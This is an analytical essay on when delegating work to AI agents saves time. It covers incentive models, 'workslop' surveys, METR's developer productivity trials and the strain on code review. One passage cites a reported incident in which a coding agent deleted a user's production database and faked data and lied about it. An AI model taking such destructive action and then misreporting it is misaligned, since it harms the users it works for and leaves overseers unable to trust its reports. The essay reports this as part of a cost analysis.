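A larger case harmed people who had not delegated anything. O'Reilly's *The price of adoption euphoria* describes how attackers took over more than 20,000 Instagram accounts through Meta's AI-assisted account recovery. They made what looked like routine requests, and the system sent password reset links to email addresses they controlled. Another part of the system should have confirmed that each address belonged to the account, but it didn't. The AI had followed its instructions, so a more accurate model might not have prevented the loss.

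Nobody can calculate a rate from such cases, because the stories don't include a count of all the sessions in which an agent could have deleted a database, including those where nothing happened. The cases also overrepresent newsworthy errors. The AI Incident Database draws on press reports, such as The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs galore* (2025), and Lemkin had announced the deletion on X. A wrong departmental total wouldn't make the news even if somebody found it, and errors that nobody finds can't appear in any collection.

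L depends heavily on the missing rate. A 3,000-hour disaster adds 30 hours to L if one accepted error in 100 causes it, but only 18 minutes if one in 10,000 does. Cases are more useful as a list of things to rule out. Before giving an agent access to the accounts, the manager can ask what the worst action it could take is and whether anybody has tested a way to undo it.

### When the worker gains and the employer loses

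The manager spends only one of the 10 hours that an ordinary error takes. Someone who counted only that hour would pass on every spreadsheet unchecked, because this takes an average of 0.45 hours (0.25 + 0.2 × 1) instead of 4, but it takes the firm 8.25 hours.

Huang and colleagues analyze this conflict in their model of delegation. Worker and employer each receive a benefit if the task succeeds and suffer a loss if it fails. By default, the worker gains 8 or loses 6, and the employer gains 14 or loses 12. The employer also bears 0.3 of the worker's effort, for example through pay. The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65% of the time, at no cost. For a worker whose own effort on the task costs 4, delegating without a check has these results:

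| | Work by hand | Delegate unchecked | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 4 = 0.5 | 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1 | +2.6 |
| Employer | 0.75 × 14 − 0.25 × 12 − 0.3 × 4 = 6.3 | 0.65 × 14 − 0.35 × 12 = 4.9 | −1.4 |

A worker who is poor at checking the AI's output has little reason to do it. At the default values, the worker does best to skip the check if even maximum effort would catch less than about 30% of the errors. If the worker could catch 29%, a full check would leave the employer 0.1 better off than manual work, but the worker 0.35 worse off than not checking. The best checker in the example voluntarily makes a moderate effort and catches 53% of the errors. Delegation then benefits the worker by 3.2 and the employer by 1.8.

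Small differences between workers can produce opposite behavior. Delegating without checking saves the worker's effort but lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points, which reduces the worker's expected payoff by 0.1 × 14 = 1.4. Among poor checkers, a worker with an effort cost of 1.39 therefore does everything by hand, while one with an effort cost of 1.41 delegates everything. The employer's result is 7.1 with the first worker and 4.9 with the second. The switch is abrupt because, in this model, delegating only some of a set of similar tasks is never the best choice. When Huang and colleagues added a cost that rises with the square of the share delegated, some workers delegated only part of their work, but harmful delegation remained.

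This is why some obvious remedies can backfire. Suppose the employer buys a better AI that succeeds 70% of the time instead of 65%. A worker who is poor at checking, and whose own effort costs 1, used to work by hand, which gave the employer 7.2. The better AI is just good enough that this worker now delegates without checking, and the employer's result falls to 6.2.

Training people to check can do the same. A worker whose effort costs 1.25 starts to delegate once a worthwhile amount of checking catches about 22% of errors. At that point the worker breaks even, but the employer loses 0.9 compared with manual work. More training would eventually make the employer better off too.

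A bonus for success can help or hurt the employer. If the employer transfers 1 point of its benefit to the worker, a poor checker whose effort costs 1.45 goes back to manual work, and the employer's result rises from 4.9 to 6.3. But the worker whose effort costs 4 still delegates everything, so the employer pays the bonus without getting any improvement and ends up with 4.25.

In the model, paying the worker for the checking itself works better, provided the employer can observe the checking. A reward of 0.2 per unit of effort gets the worker who could catch 29% of errors to check a little, which reduces the employer's loss from 1.4 to 1.1.

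Huang and colleagues chose these values to illustrate the thresholds. The conflict depends on the AI being less accurate than the worker. If the AI and the worker each succeeded 75% of the time, delegating without checking would leave both the worker and the employer better off than manual work. The employer might still want more checking than the worker would choose.

### Poor work passed to colleagues

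Colleagues bear part of the loss when someone sends them AI output without checking it. In *Why People Create AI "Workslop"—and How to Stop It*, Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock (2026) use "workslop" to mean low-effort AI work that looks polished but leaves the recipient to do the thinking. They blame management more than the technology.

The best-known figures come from an online survey of 1,150 full-time US desk workers that the coaching company BetterUp ran with Stanford's Social Media Lab in August and September 2025. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* reports that 40% of respondents had received workslop in the previous month and that each incident took about two hours to resolve. It estimates the cost at $186 a month per employee and $9 million a year for a company of 10,000.

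Those last two figures fit together if the $186 a month applies only to recipients, whose share The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI 'workslop' is rotting companies from the inside* gives as 41%. The average cost across all employees would then be about $76 a month. If the $186 applied to all 10,000 people, the total would be about $22 million a year, which doesn't match the other figure.

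The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds* reports another result that looks too high. Respondents estimated that 15.4% of all the work content they received was workslop. At $40 an hour and two hours per incident, $186 a month covers only two or three incidents. If those were 15.4% of what a person received, the total would be about 16 items a month, which many office workers get in a day. Either respondents overestimated the share or they ignored most of the workslop.

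Respondents reported the time and salary figures themselves, and BetterUp advertises its platform as a remedy on the same page. Recipients also had to guess whether AI had produced what they were reading, and colleagues were sending each other empty memos long before AI. More importantly for L, the survey measures only time spent on poor output that a sender let through and a recipient caught, so it leaves out errors that both missed.

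*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey at the software company JetBrains in which 55% of 299 employees said they had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated. The share was 73% among team leads and 50% among other employees. Handling this material took an average of 1.6 hours a week. Technical staff who rated their coding agents reported a median saving of 10 hours a week, which doesn't account for time spent on other people's AI output. If both figures are roughly right, colleagues lose much less time than the agents save, but people tend to notice the time they save more readily than the work they create for others. JetBrains also sells AI coding tools, so its staff may be more skilled with them, or view them more favorably, than most users.

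The same pattern appears in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), where 187 respondents, or 18.9%, described AI as moving work to the recipient instead of eliminating it. One objected to colleagues who label a document as AI-generated and ask the reader to verify it: "it's as if they're subcontracting the work to ME!" Another said they would "be on guard for any future work" from such a sender. The recipient then loses time beyond the original error, because they will spend longer checking that colleague's good work too.

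### Losses outside the firm

A firm can also pass losses to customers, suppliers and strangers. Suppose that 36 of the 40 hours fall on outsiders who can't make the firm compensate them. The firm's own loss is then 4 hours, the same as redoing the spreadsheet, so checking never saves the firm time. Unchecked delegation takes the firm 0.25 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.05 hours instead of 4. Outsiders lose 7.2 hours per spreadsheet, so the combined total is still 8.25 hours.

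Catalini and colleagues argue that this could happen across the whole economy. In their model, a firm chooses a verification budget B to minimize

C(B) + ℓ(1 − τ)(1 − s(B))Lₐ.

C(B) is what the firm spends on verification, and Lₐ is the amount of work agents do. The share of that work people can verify, s(B), rises with the budget, and τ measures how closely the agents' goals match what people want. ℓ is the price the firm pays for unverified harm, through lawsuits, insurance premiums or a damaged reputation. If ℓ is zero, everything after C(B) equals zero and the firm spends as little on verification as it can.

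Competition then pushes firms toward tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Catalini and colleagues warn of a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output rises sharply but much of it only looks valuable. Their main remedy is to raise ℓ through liability rules and insurance, supported by standard incident reports and records that outsiders can audit. MIT Sloan reports that Catalini thinks competitive pressure to deploy AI makes it unrealistic to restrict it to assisting people.

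In the invoice example, partial liability is enough to make the firm check the agent's work. If the firm had to bear 20 of the 40 hours, delegating would take it 4.25 hours without checking and 2.76 with checking. Checking would also reduce the total for everyone from 8.25 hours to 3.96.

The theory supports the direction of this effect but not its size. Catalini and colleagues don't estimate how much harm firms currently avoid paying for, and a firm that loses customers after a bad error already bears some of the harm.

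Another reply is to limit L instead of speeding up checks. With the backup described above, unchecked delegation takes 2.4 hours per spreadsheet, against 4 by hand, so the manager's limited time for checking no longer determines whether delegation is worthwhile. O'Reilly proposes such caps in ordinary code, which compares an agent's proposed action with independent records before allowing it. For invoices, one rule could block a second payment on the same invoice number. Another could stop the agent if its average discount to customers stayed close to the permitted maximum for a week, which would catch a pattern of small losses that no single decision reveals. These rules take effort to write but almost none to run, and they also block some harmless actions.

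O'Reilly recommends this for routine transactions, where somebody can state in advance what must never happen. Rules help much less with open-ended work. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) says that reliable checkers that take few resources to run exist only in formal domains such as mathematical proofs, running programs and games. Other work is harder to check, according to *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), because the written requirements may not capture what people want and the tests may not match the conditions in which the work will be used. For example, a rule against double payments wouldn't catch an invoice booked to the wrong department.

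A firm won't necessarily install a cap on losses, even a cheap one. Comparing each email address with the one on file would have been a simple rule for Instagram's account recovery, but the account owners, who suffered the loss, couldn't add it.

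## What trials with individual developers have measured

The hours in the invoice task are invented, but researchers have measured real hours for programming. They let developers use AI on some tasks but not on others and compared how long the tasks took. The time for a task with AI includes handing it over, checking the result and redoing any rejected work, so researchers can tell whether AI saves time without estimating each part separately.

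### METR's 2025 trial

The best-known trial found that AI made developers slower. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which METR ran with 16 programmers in the first half of 2025. Each worked on a large open-source project, with five years' experience of it on average. They listed 246 real tasks, mostly bug fixes and new features that took about two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI on each task, with equal probability. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

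Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economics experts had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%.

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: the developers' overoptimism about AI, their familiarity with the projects, the size and complexity of the code, the unreliability of the AI's output, and its lack of access to things the developers knew but had never written down. Errors in the self-reported times don't seem to explain the result, since screen recordings of the same tasks showed almost the same slowdown.

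The METR trial had only 16 participants, and its result might differ with other developers and tasks. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates by how much. Because a single trial can't show how much trials differ, it uses the variation typically found between trials in medicine and economics. It puts the chance that early-2025 AI slowed developers on average at 66% to 79%, depending on the assumptions. If trials vary as much as the widest of these assumptions allows, the average effect could be anything from 55% less time to 193% more. That range is wide mainly because of the variation taken from other fields.

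### Where the time went

Prompting and waiting are part of the handover cost A, and reviewing is the checking cost V. Becker and colleagues measured these by labeling what developers were doing in screen recordings, in steps of about ten seconds. On 44 recorded tasks with AI allowed, developers spent about 4% of their time waiting for the AI and 9% reviewing and cleaning up its output, or about 5 and 11 minutes of a two-hour task. They also spent time writing prompts and were idle somewhat more than when working without AI.

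Waiting and reviewing account for only part of the slowdown. A task that would have taken 100 minutes by hand took 119 with AI. If the recorded tasks were typical, waiting and reviewing took about 15 of those minutes. The other 104 were spent coding, testing, reading, prompting and idling, which is still more than the 100 minutes the task would have taken by hand. Developers spent a smaller share of their time coding and searching for information, but prompting and the other activities took up whatever time that saved.

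The nearest equivalent to the success rate p is the share of the AI's code that developers accepted, which was below 44%. The match is rough because developers can accept bad code and reject good code. The figure probably overstates how often the code was usable as delivered, since all the developers said they had to modify AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes.

If an AI succeeds 44% of the time and the developer's review never misjudges its code, using it saves time only when prompting, waiting and reviewing take less than 44% of the time needed to write the code by hand. That limit is hard to meet for a developer who writes the code quickly. One developer reported wasting at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing all the changes and starting again without it.

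Familiarity with a project reduces H, the time a developer would need to do the task alone, but doesn't make the AI much quicker to instruct. Suppose prompting, waiting and reviewing take half an hour in all. For a developer who could do the task in an hour, the AI must succeed 50% of the time to break even, but for one who would need four hours, 12.5% is enough. A developer new to the project may also review more slowly and miss more errors, so the real difference is probably smaller. Consistent with this, developers in the trial lost more time on the kinds of task they knew best. One who had never worked with Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares changes, estimated that AI had saved three hours.

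Much of this work was assistance rather than delegation. Developers used Cursor's agent on 55% of the tasks where AI was allowed and its chat on 48%, and they often gave the AI only part of a task. Delegating whole tasks would have taken fewer prompts, but the agents of early 2025 weren't ready for that. In METR's preliminary tests, agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a change in these projects, but they typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules.

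### The follow-up, and the tasks it missed

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as more developers were starting to use agents such as Claude Code and Codex. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results. The trial covered more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories. Ten of its 57 developers had also taken part in the first trial.

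| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign means tasks took less time, though METR's wording, "a speedup of -18%", is easy to misread as a slowdown. Both intervals for the second trial include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group. The gap between the two groups could also easily be due to chance.

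METR (2026) nevertheless thinks the true gain was larger, because the trial missed the developers and tasks that AI would have helped most. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to refuse. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand.

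Leaving out a few tasks of that kind can hide most of the gain. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves 4% of the time, and one task that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with an agent. If the developer submits only the first nine, the trial will measure a 4% saving. Across all ten, AI cuts the total from 38 hours to about 19.

Some problems also arose after tasks were randomly assigned. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something unrelated while an agent ran and didn't know how much time to report. Reporting the agent's whole running time would overstate how much of the developer's time delegation took.

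It is hard to tell how much larger the gain was. METR notes that selection seems to have affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. TFD (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found an overall speedup of 6%. The speedup was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the rest, so their expectations were somewhat informative. For the developer who gained most, TFD estimated 25%. TFD got a speedup of about 20% by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and resembled the best cases in the data. It chose these assumptions to favor a large speedup, but even 20% would be too low if the missing tasks were mostly like the 20-hour ones.

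### Experiments that found gains

Becker and colleagues compare METR's first trial with several earlier experiments that found AI helped programmers. Two of these were field experiments on ordinary work. Cui and colleagues found that developers with AI produced 26% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Gambacorta and colleagues found a 55% increase in lines of code. Neither experiment used a model as capable as GPT-4, so better AI can't be the reason they found gains when METR found a slowdown.

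Part of the difference may come from what the researchers counted. A developer can split one change into two pull requests, and an AI can use more lines than a person to do the same thing. METR avoided this problem by having developers define each task before they knew whether they could use AI on it. In its trial, developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour of work when they could use AI, although this difference could be due to chance. Since the work also took 19% longer, they wrote about 24% more code per hour worked, so counting lines instead of hours would have made AI appear to speed them up.

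Timing a fixed list of tasks, as METR did, has the opposite weakness, because it leaves out any extra work that AI makes possible. If AI frees a developer to make a useful bug fix that nobody would otherwise have made, a count of pull requests includes that fix.

The kind of task also matters. In a laboratory experiment, Peng and colleagues asked programmers to write a basic web server and found that AI made them 56% faster. The task was small and self-contained, and the programmers could see the automatic tests their program had to pass, which made V small. The AI had probably also seen many similar programs in training, which would raise p. By contrast, METR's developers had to fit each change into more than a million lines of existing code and satisfy strict reviewers.

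Other research generally finds that less experienced workers gain more from AI, as the formula implies for people with a high H. Becker and colleagues therefore consider their slowdown compatible with large gains on small new projects or unfamiliar code. A developer deciding what to delegate should probably start with that kind of work rather than code they could rewrite from memory.

### Faster work and more valuable work

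As fewer developers agreed to work without AI, METR also tried methods that don't require them to. Between February and April 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median answers to three questions about the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times.

METR (2026) uses an example to explain why the speedup on work done with AI should exceed the gain in value. A programmer writes four documents and four pull requests a day, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request, and the programmer starts writing eight a day along with the four documents. The original day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a speedup of 33%. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, which looks like a speedup of 50%. The gain in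 value lies somewhere between the two, because the programmer chose to write the extra pull requests only once they took less time.

As AI gets faster, the gap widens between the gain on the work developers did before AI and the gain on the work they do with it. If a pull request takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI, the first gain is 67% and the second is 200%. In METR's example, the value of the work would rise by 124%.

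METR calls a task a "Cadillac task" if people do it only because AI has made it quick and it is worth much less than the time it would take by hand. For such a task, the break-even formula should use the value of the result instead of H, because nobody would do the work without the agent. Suppose the office manager also has the agent break spending down by week. That would take 4 hours by hand, but the result is worth only 1.5 hours of the manager's time to the firm. With a perfect check and 1 hour of handover and checking, the break-even success rate is 1/1.5, or 67%, instead of the 25% that H would give. This assumes that the manager does without the breakdown if the agent gets it wrong.

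Cadillac tasks also inflate speedup estimates based on records of agents' work. In January 2026, Amy Deng of METR analyzed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven colleagues. An AI judge estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and Deng compared these estimates with the time the colleagues were active. By this measure, AI made them between 1.5 and 13 times as fast on the tasks they used it for.

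Deng treats these figures as a loose upper limit on the real gain. In a sample of eight pull requests by one person, about 47% of the estimated manual time was for work that person wouldn't have done without AI. The judge also tended to estimate longer times than people did. The figures cover only work done with Claude Code. Someone who is four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings gets through 2.5 times as much work overall.

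The person with the highest figure ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, and the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Running agents in parallel may save a lot of time, since the person can instruct one while another works, but the agents may also do more work that nobody needed.

Epoch AI applied Deng's approach to 41 main contributors to OpenAI's Codex software. On 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier, they produced code that AI judges estimated would take more than 24 hours to write by hand. Epoch regards the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

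### Comparing two models on one task

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in November in which participants all had eight hours of active work to speed up the same script for fine-tuning an AI model. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants couldn't choose tasks that suit AI, and because everyone had an AI, the pilot avoided losing people who won't work without one. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

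The pilot compares people using Fable 5 with people using Opus 4.6 and doesn't compare either group with people working without AI. If Opus 4.6 made no difference to people's speed on this task, people with Fable 5 would be 1.8 times as fast as people working alone. If Opus 4.6 doubled people's speed, people with Fable 5 would be 3.6 times as fast. The pilot's results fit both cases, so they are more useful for choosing an agent than for deciding whether to delegate. The task also suits AI unusually well, because anyone can measure a script's speed by running it. Better models may save less time on work that takes a person an hour to judge.

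### Feeling faster

The developers in METR's first trial had a fair idea of which tasks would take long. Their forecasts correlated with actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. But they misjudged how much difference AI would make, and their estimates of that difference barely improved after they finished the tasks.

Becker and colleagues don't establish why the developers thought AI had sped them up. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial, so they may have mistaken easier work for faster work. Glyph suggests that people remember the quick successes and forget the failed prompts, which would also fit. Because the developers could ignore the AI whenever they expected it to slow them down, their optimism may have caused part of the slowdown by leading them to use AI on tasks they would have finished sooner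 alone.

Anyone who estimates H after using AI could make the same mistake. A task that took METR's developers 119 minutes with AI would have taken about 100 by hand. But a developer who believes AI saved 20% will think it would have taken 149 minutes, which overestimates H by about half.

If the office manager made an error of that size, they would think the invoice task takes 6 hours by hand, when it really takes 4. With the check that catches 70% of errors and the 40-hour loss, they would calculate a break-even success rate of 69% instead of the true 80%. They might then delegate to an agent that is right 70% of the time, expecting to save about 8 minutes per spreadsheet, but lose an average of 1.4 hours on each.

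Overestimating p by ten percentage points would do about as much damage, and misjudging the checking time would do less. METR's developers gave only an overall estimate after the trial, so the results don't show which of these quantities people misjudge most.

The survey gives some further reason to distrust such impressions. The median respondent thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. METR's staff, who knew about that trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could see the finished work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

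Misperception doesn't fully explain the gap between the survey's threefold speedup and the second trial's few percent. Respondents had newer tools, and the survey's speed question covered the tasks they chose to do with AI. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

The manager could toss a coin to decide whether to do each spreadsheet by hand or delegate it, and record how long each one takes. Those records are a better guide than memory, but small trials of this kind detect only large effects. If the AI made no difference, a trial of 20 tasks as varied as METR's would give a confidence interval from about 42% less time to 72% more. Such a trial could detect an agent that halves the time, but not one that saves 20%. Quarterly spreadsheets vary less than programming tasks, so the manager would probably get a more precise answer.

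### Errors that appear after the clock stops

METR's first trial counted the time a developer spent on a task both before and after a colleague reviewed the work. Changes requested in review took an average of 15 minutes with AI and 9 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The total left out the reviewer's own time and any errors found after the project had adopted the change. Becker and colleagues expect few such errors because these projects have very strict reviews, but this assumption would be risky in an office where nobody reviews the manager's spreadsheets.

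Even a small increase in silent failures could outweigh the effects these trials measured. If each failure takes 40 hours to fix, as in the invoice task, one more per 100 tasks adds 24 minutes to the average task. On a two-hour task, the 19% slowdown is about 23 minutes, and the 4% saving for new developers in the second trial would be about 5 minutes. One more silent failure per 500 tasks would cancel that saving.

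AI could also reduce late errors. Some developers in the second trial told METR that they wrote a different amount of documentation or tests when they could use AI, and additional tests might catch faults that would otherwise surface months later. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in late errors from 2% to 3% of tasks, researchers would need a much larger trial that followed about 3,800 tasks done with AI and as many done without.

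Deng's transcript method can even count a silent failure as time saved. The AI judge is instructed to treat a task as successful if the user moves on to a new topic without complaint, as a user would after accepting a wrong result without noticing.

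## What happens to review when a whole firm delegates

METR's first trial left out the time colleagues spent reviewing the developers' code. If everyone in a firm delegates, the same few reviewers receive all the extra work. Suppose one person in finance checks the spreadsheets from every department. A manager who works by hand finishes two in an eight-hour day, and the reviewer takes 1.5 hours to check both. A manager who spent the day only writing instructions for agents could send 32, which would take 24 hours to check.

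### How long work waits for a reviewer

Queueing theory gives a simple estimate of the delay. Let ρ be the load, the share of the time that the reviewer is busy, and let W be the average wait before a check begins, measured in review-lengths. A new spreadsheet has to wait for those already in line, of which there are ρW on average. With probability ρ the reviewer is also in the middle of a check. In the standard textbook model that check has a full review-length left on average, because a long check is more likely than a short one to be the one in progress. So W = ρW + ρ, which gives

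W = ρ/(1 − ρ).

If the reviewer has 30 hours a week for 45-minute checks, the limit is 40 spreadsheets a week.

| Spreadsheets a week | Load | Average wait in review-lengths | Average wait in the reviewer's hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 1 | 0.75 |
| 32 | 80% | 4 | 3 |
| 36 | 90% | 9 | 6.75 |
| 38 | 95% | 19 | 14.25 |

Four more spreadsheets a week, on top of 32, more than double the wait. At 40 the queue grows without limit.

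The manager who sends the extra work bears little of this delay. A 33rd spreadsheet each week waits 3.5 hours but adds a total of 17 hours to the waits of the other 32. A 37th adds 90 hours to the waits of the other 36. Managers may therefore delegate too much as a group, even if each is right to delegate based on their own delay.

A long wait can cancel the saving even if the manager does other work in the meantime. Delegating the invoice task saves two minutes on average, so a manager who needs three minutes to get back into the task after the wait loses time.

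The model assumes that work arrives at random, that reviews vary widely in length and that one person does them all. If every review took exactly 45 minutes, the average wait would be half as long. If two reviewers shared one queue, could each check any spreadsheet and were each busy 80% of the time, the average wait would fall from 4 times the average review length to 1.8 times.

### What happened at software firms

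Software firms record their reviews, so researchers can look for this bottleneck. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from Jellyfish, which makes software that tracks engineering teams' work. The data cover code changes, calendars, AI tool use, and "issues", the work items that a team marks as resolved once the code is in use.

Because the firms adopted AI agents at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare the change at a firm that had just adopted agents with the change over the same months at firms that adopted them later or never. This method is called staggered difference-in-differences. If pull requests rise from 100 to 140 at the adopting firm and from 100 to 110 at the others, the estimated effect of the agents is 30 of the extra 40.

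That is correct only if the firms would have developed alike without agents. Chen and Stratton argue that the date of adoption depends on how long security checks, legal approval and pilots take, which plausibly has little to do with a firm's growth. A firm that rushed approval because it was about to launch a big product would break the assumption, since its output would have risen even without agents.

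The estimates changed considerably between the paper's August and November versions. Woodruff (2026) summarizes the November version in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

| | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Data end in | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | Small, not significant; rules out more than +12% | +13.7%, borderline significant |

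The new estimate for resolved issues is higher than the largest increase compatible with the August version's data. The extra five months may explain this, because agents improved and spread, but the set of firms also changed. A borderline result is also compatible with anything from almost no effect to about twice the estimate. In both versions, finished work grew much less than code. In the November version, the percentage gain in resolved issues was 38% of the percentage gain in pull requests.

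If issues became bigger, counting them would hide some of the gain. In August, Chen and Stratton tested for this by using machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found no evidence that the predicted time had changed.

Reviews slowed down. According to Woodruff, the time from submitting a pull request to its approval rose by 56.1%. The wait for a reviewer grew by 59.9%, the review itself took 58.5% longer, and reviewers left 38.6% more comments per change. Chen and Stratton estimate that coding labor fell by 22.7% and review labor rose by 43.4%.

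Review labor rose by almost exactly as much as the number of lines, so reviewers seem to have spent about as much effort per line as before. This is a weaker claim than Woodruff's conclusion that firms responded by "reading harder". Labor per pull request rose only about 6%, so most of the 58.5% increase would be time between rounds of comments, when nobody was reading. These estimates come from different parts of the study, so the close match between labor and lines could be a coincidence, but it suggests that V, which counts working time, rose far less than the delays did.

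A small increase in load can cause long delays. The queue formula gives a 60% longer wait when reviewers go from being busy 80% of the time to 86.5%.

Hiring more reviewers may help less than the formula implies. In the November data, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews. If only one person on a team understands the payment system, changes to it wait for that person, even when other colleagues are free.

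The paper also simulates software output through 2031. Output rises by 57.8% and then levels off if review keeps improving at its present pace, but rises by 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding. These projections depend on the model's assumptions about AI progress, so the contrast between them is more useful than either figure.

### Why bug reports didn't rise

Woodruff reports no significant change in bug reports per developer after adoption, with a slightly negative estimate. Since each developer's team was producing more, reported bugs per finished piece of work probably fell.

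One explanation is that reviewers caught the additional errors. This fits the rise in comments per change and the August finding that a larger share of changes needed revision. In the formula's terms, the firms would have kept silent failures down by spending more time on checking and accepting longer delays. Woodruff, who had claimed days earlier that most teams respond to the flood of code by approving it unread, withdrew that claim after reading the paper.

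But somebody has to notice a bug and report it, which can take months. Suppose a firm adopts agents six months before the data end, its code then contains 30% more errors, and an error takes six months on average to surface. Only 37% of the extra errors would have surfaced by the end of the data, so bug reports over those six months would be up by just 11%, which could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The data also don't record outages. One of the 21 engineers Chen and Stratton interviewed described outages caused by AI-written code, after which the company required senior approval for such code.

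Other evidence on late errors is mixed. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites figures from the analytics vendor Faros AI, which studied over 10,000 developers in 2025. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, took 91% longer to review them and had 9% more bugs. They also completed 21% more tasks, so bugs per task were about 10% lower. The difference between the two data sets is therefore smaller than the bug counts alone suggest.

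*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) tracked what happened to merged pull requests in popular public projects. Agents' changes needed no more follow-up work per line than human ones, though this measure understates the burden if agents write more lines for the same purpose. The odds that developers later undid a change ranged from half the baseline for the best agent to 1.31 times the baseline for the worst. A firm's late errors may depend as much on which agent it chose as on how well it reviews.

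Review probably caught many of the extra errors, because reviewers sent more work back. The bug counts can't show that it caught all of them, and one more silent failure per 100 tasks would be enough to matter in the invoice example.

### What reviewers say about their work

Reviewers describe a less thorough process than the Jellyfish data imply. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company. Three of the paper's four authors work at Microsoft. Among developers who had reviewed code before AI-assisted writing, 56% said keeping up with the volume had become harder and 22% said easier.

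| Since AI-assisted writing | More often | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |

When an author can't explain a change, V rises because the reviewer has to work out what the code is for. Reviewers used to go easier on colleagues whose code usually worked. One interviewee now reviews every pull request as closely as an intern's, because a colleague's record is weak evidence about code the colleague may not have read.

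These answers don't contradict Chen and Stratton's findings. A review can take longer and still be less thorough than the reviewer would like if the change is bigger and the reviewer has ten other changes waiting. However, about 9% of the people contacted responded, and those struggling with reviews may have been more likely to respond.

AI review tools had not removed the bottleneck. Of those asked, 78% thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% thought it had made them faster. Yet none of the four measures of AI use or exposure was associated with less difficulty keeping up, and people who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who hadn't. Newman and colleagues suspect that heavy workloads drive people to use AI, so the comparison can't show that AI is useless. Somebody still has to check the AI's comments, as 89% of those who received them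 did. People may also be wrong that AI makes them faster, as METR's developers were.

When respondents picked the two most helpful strategies, they most often included requiring authors to review their own work before submitting it. The survey didn't test whether this works, but the queue formula shows why it might. Suppose the finance reviewer is busy 90% of the time. If managers first make the five-minute comparison with the accounts, they catch half of the wrong spreadsheets and redo those by hand, so 10% fewer spreadsheets reach the reviewer. The reviewer is then busy 81% of the time, and the average wait falls from 6.75 hours to 3.2.

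Public projects show a different pattern from the Jellyfish firms. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers before and after agents appeared in their projects, and compared them with 228 developers in projects without agent activity. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends. AI could be part of those trends if developers in the comparison group used it privately.

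### Code written and software released

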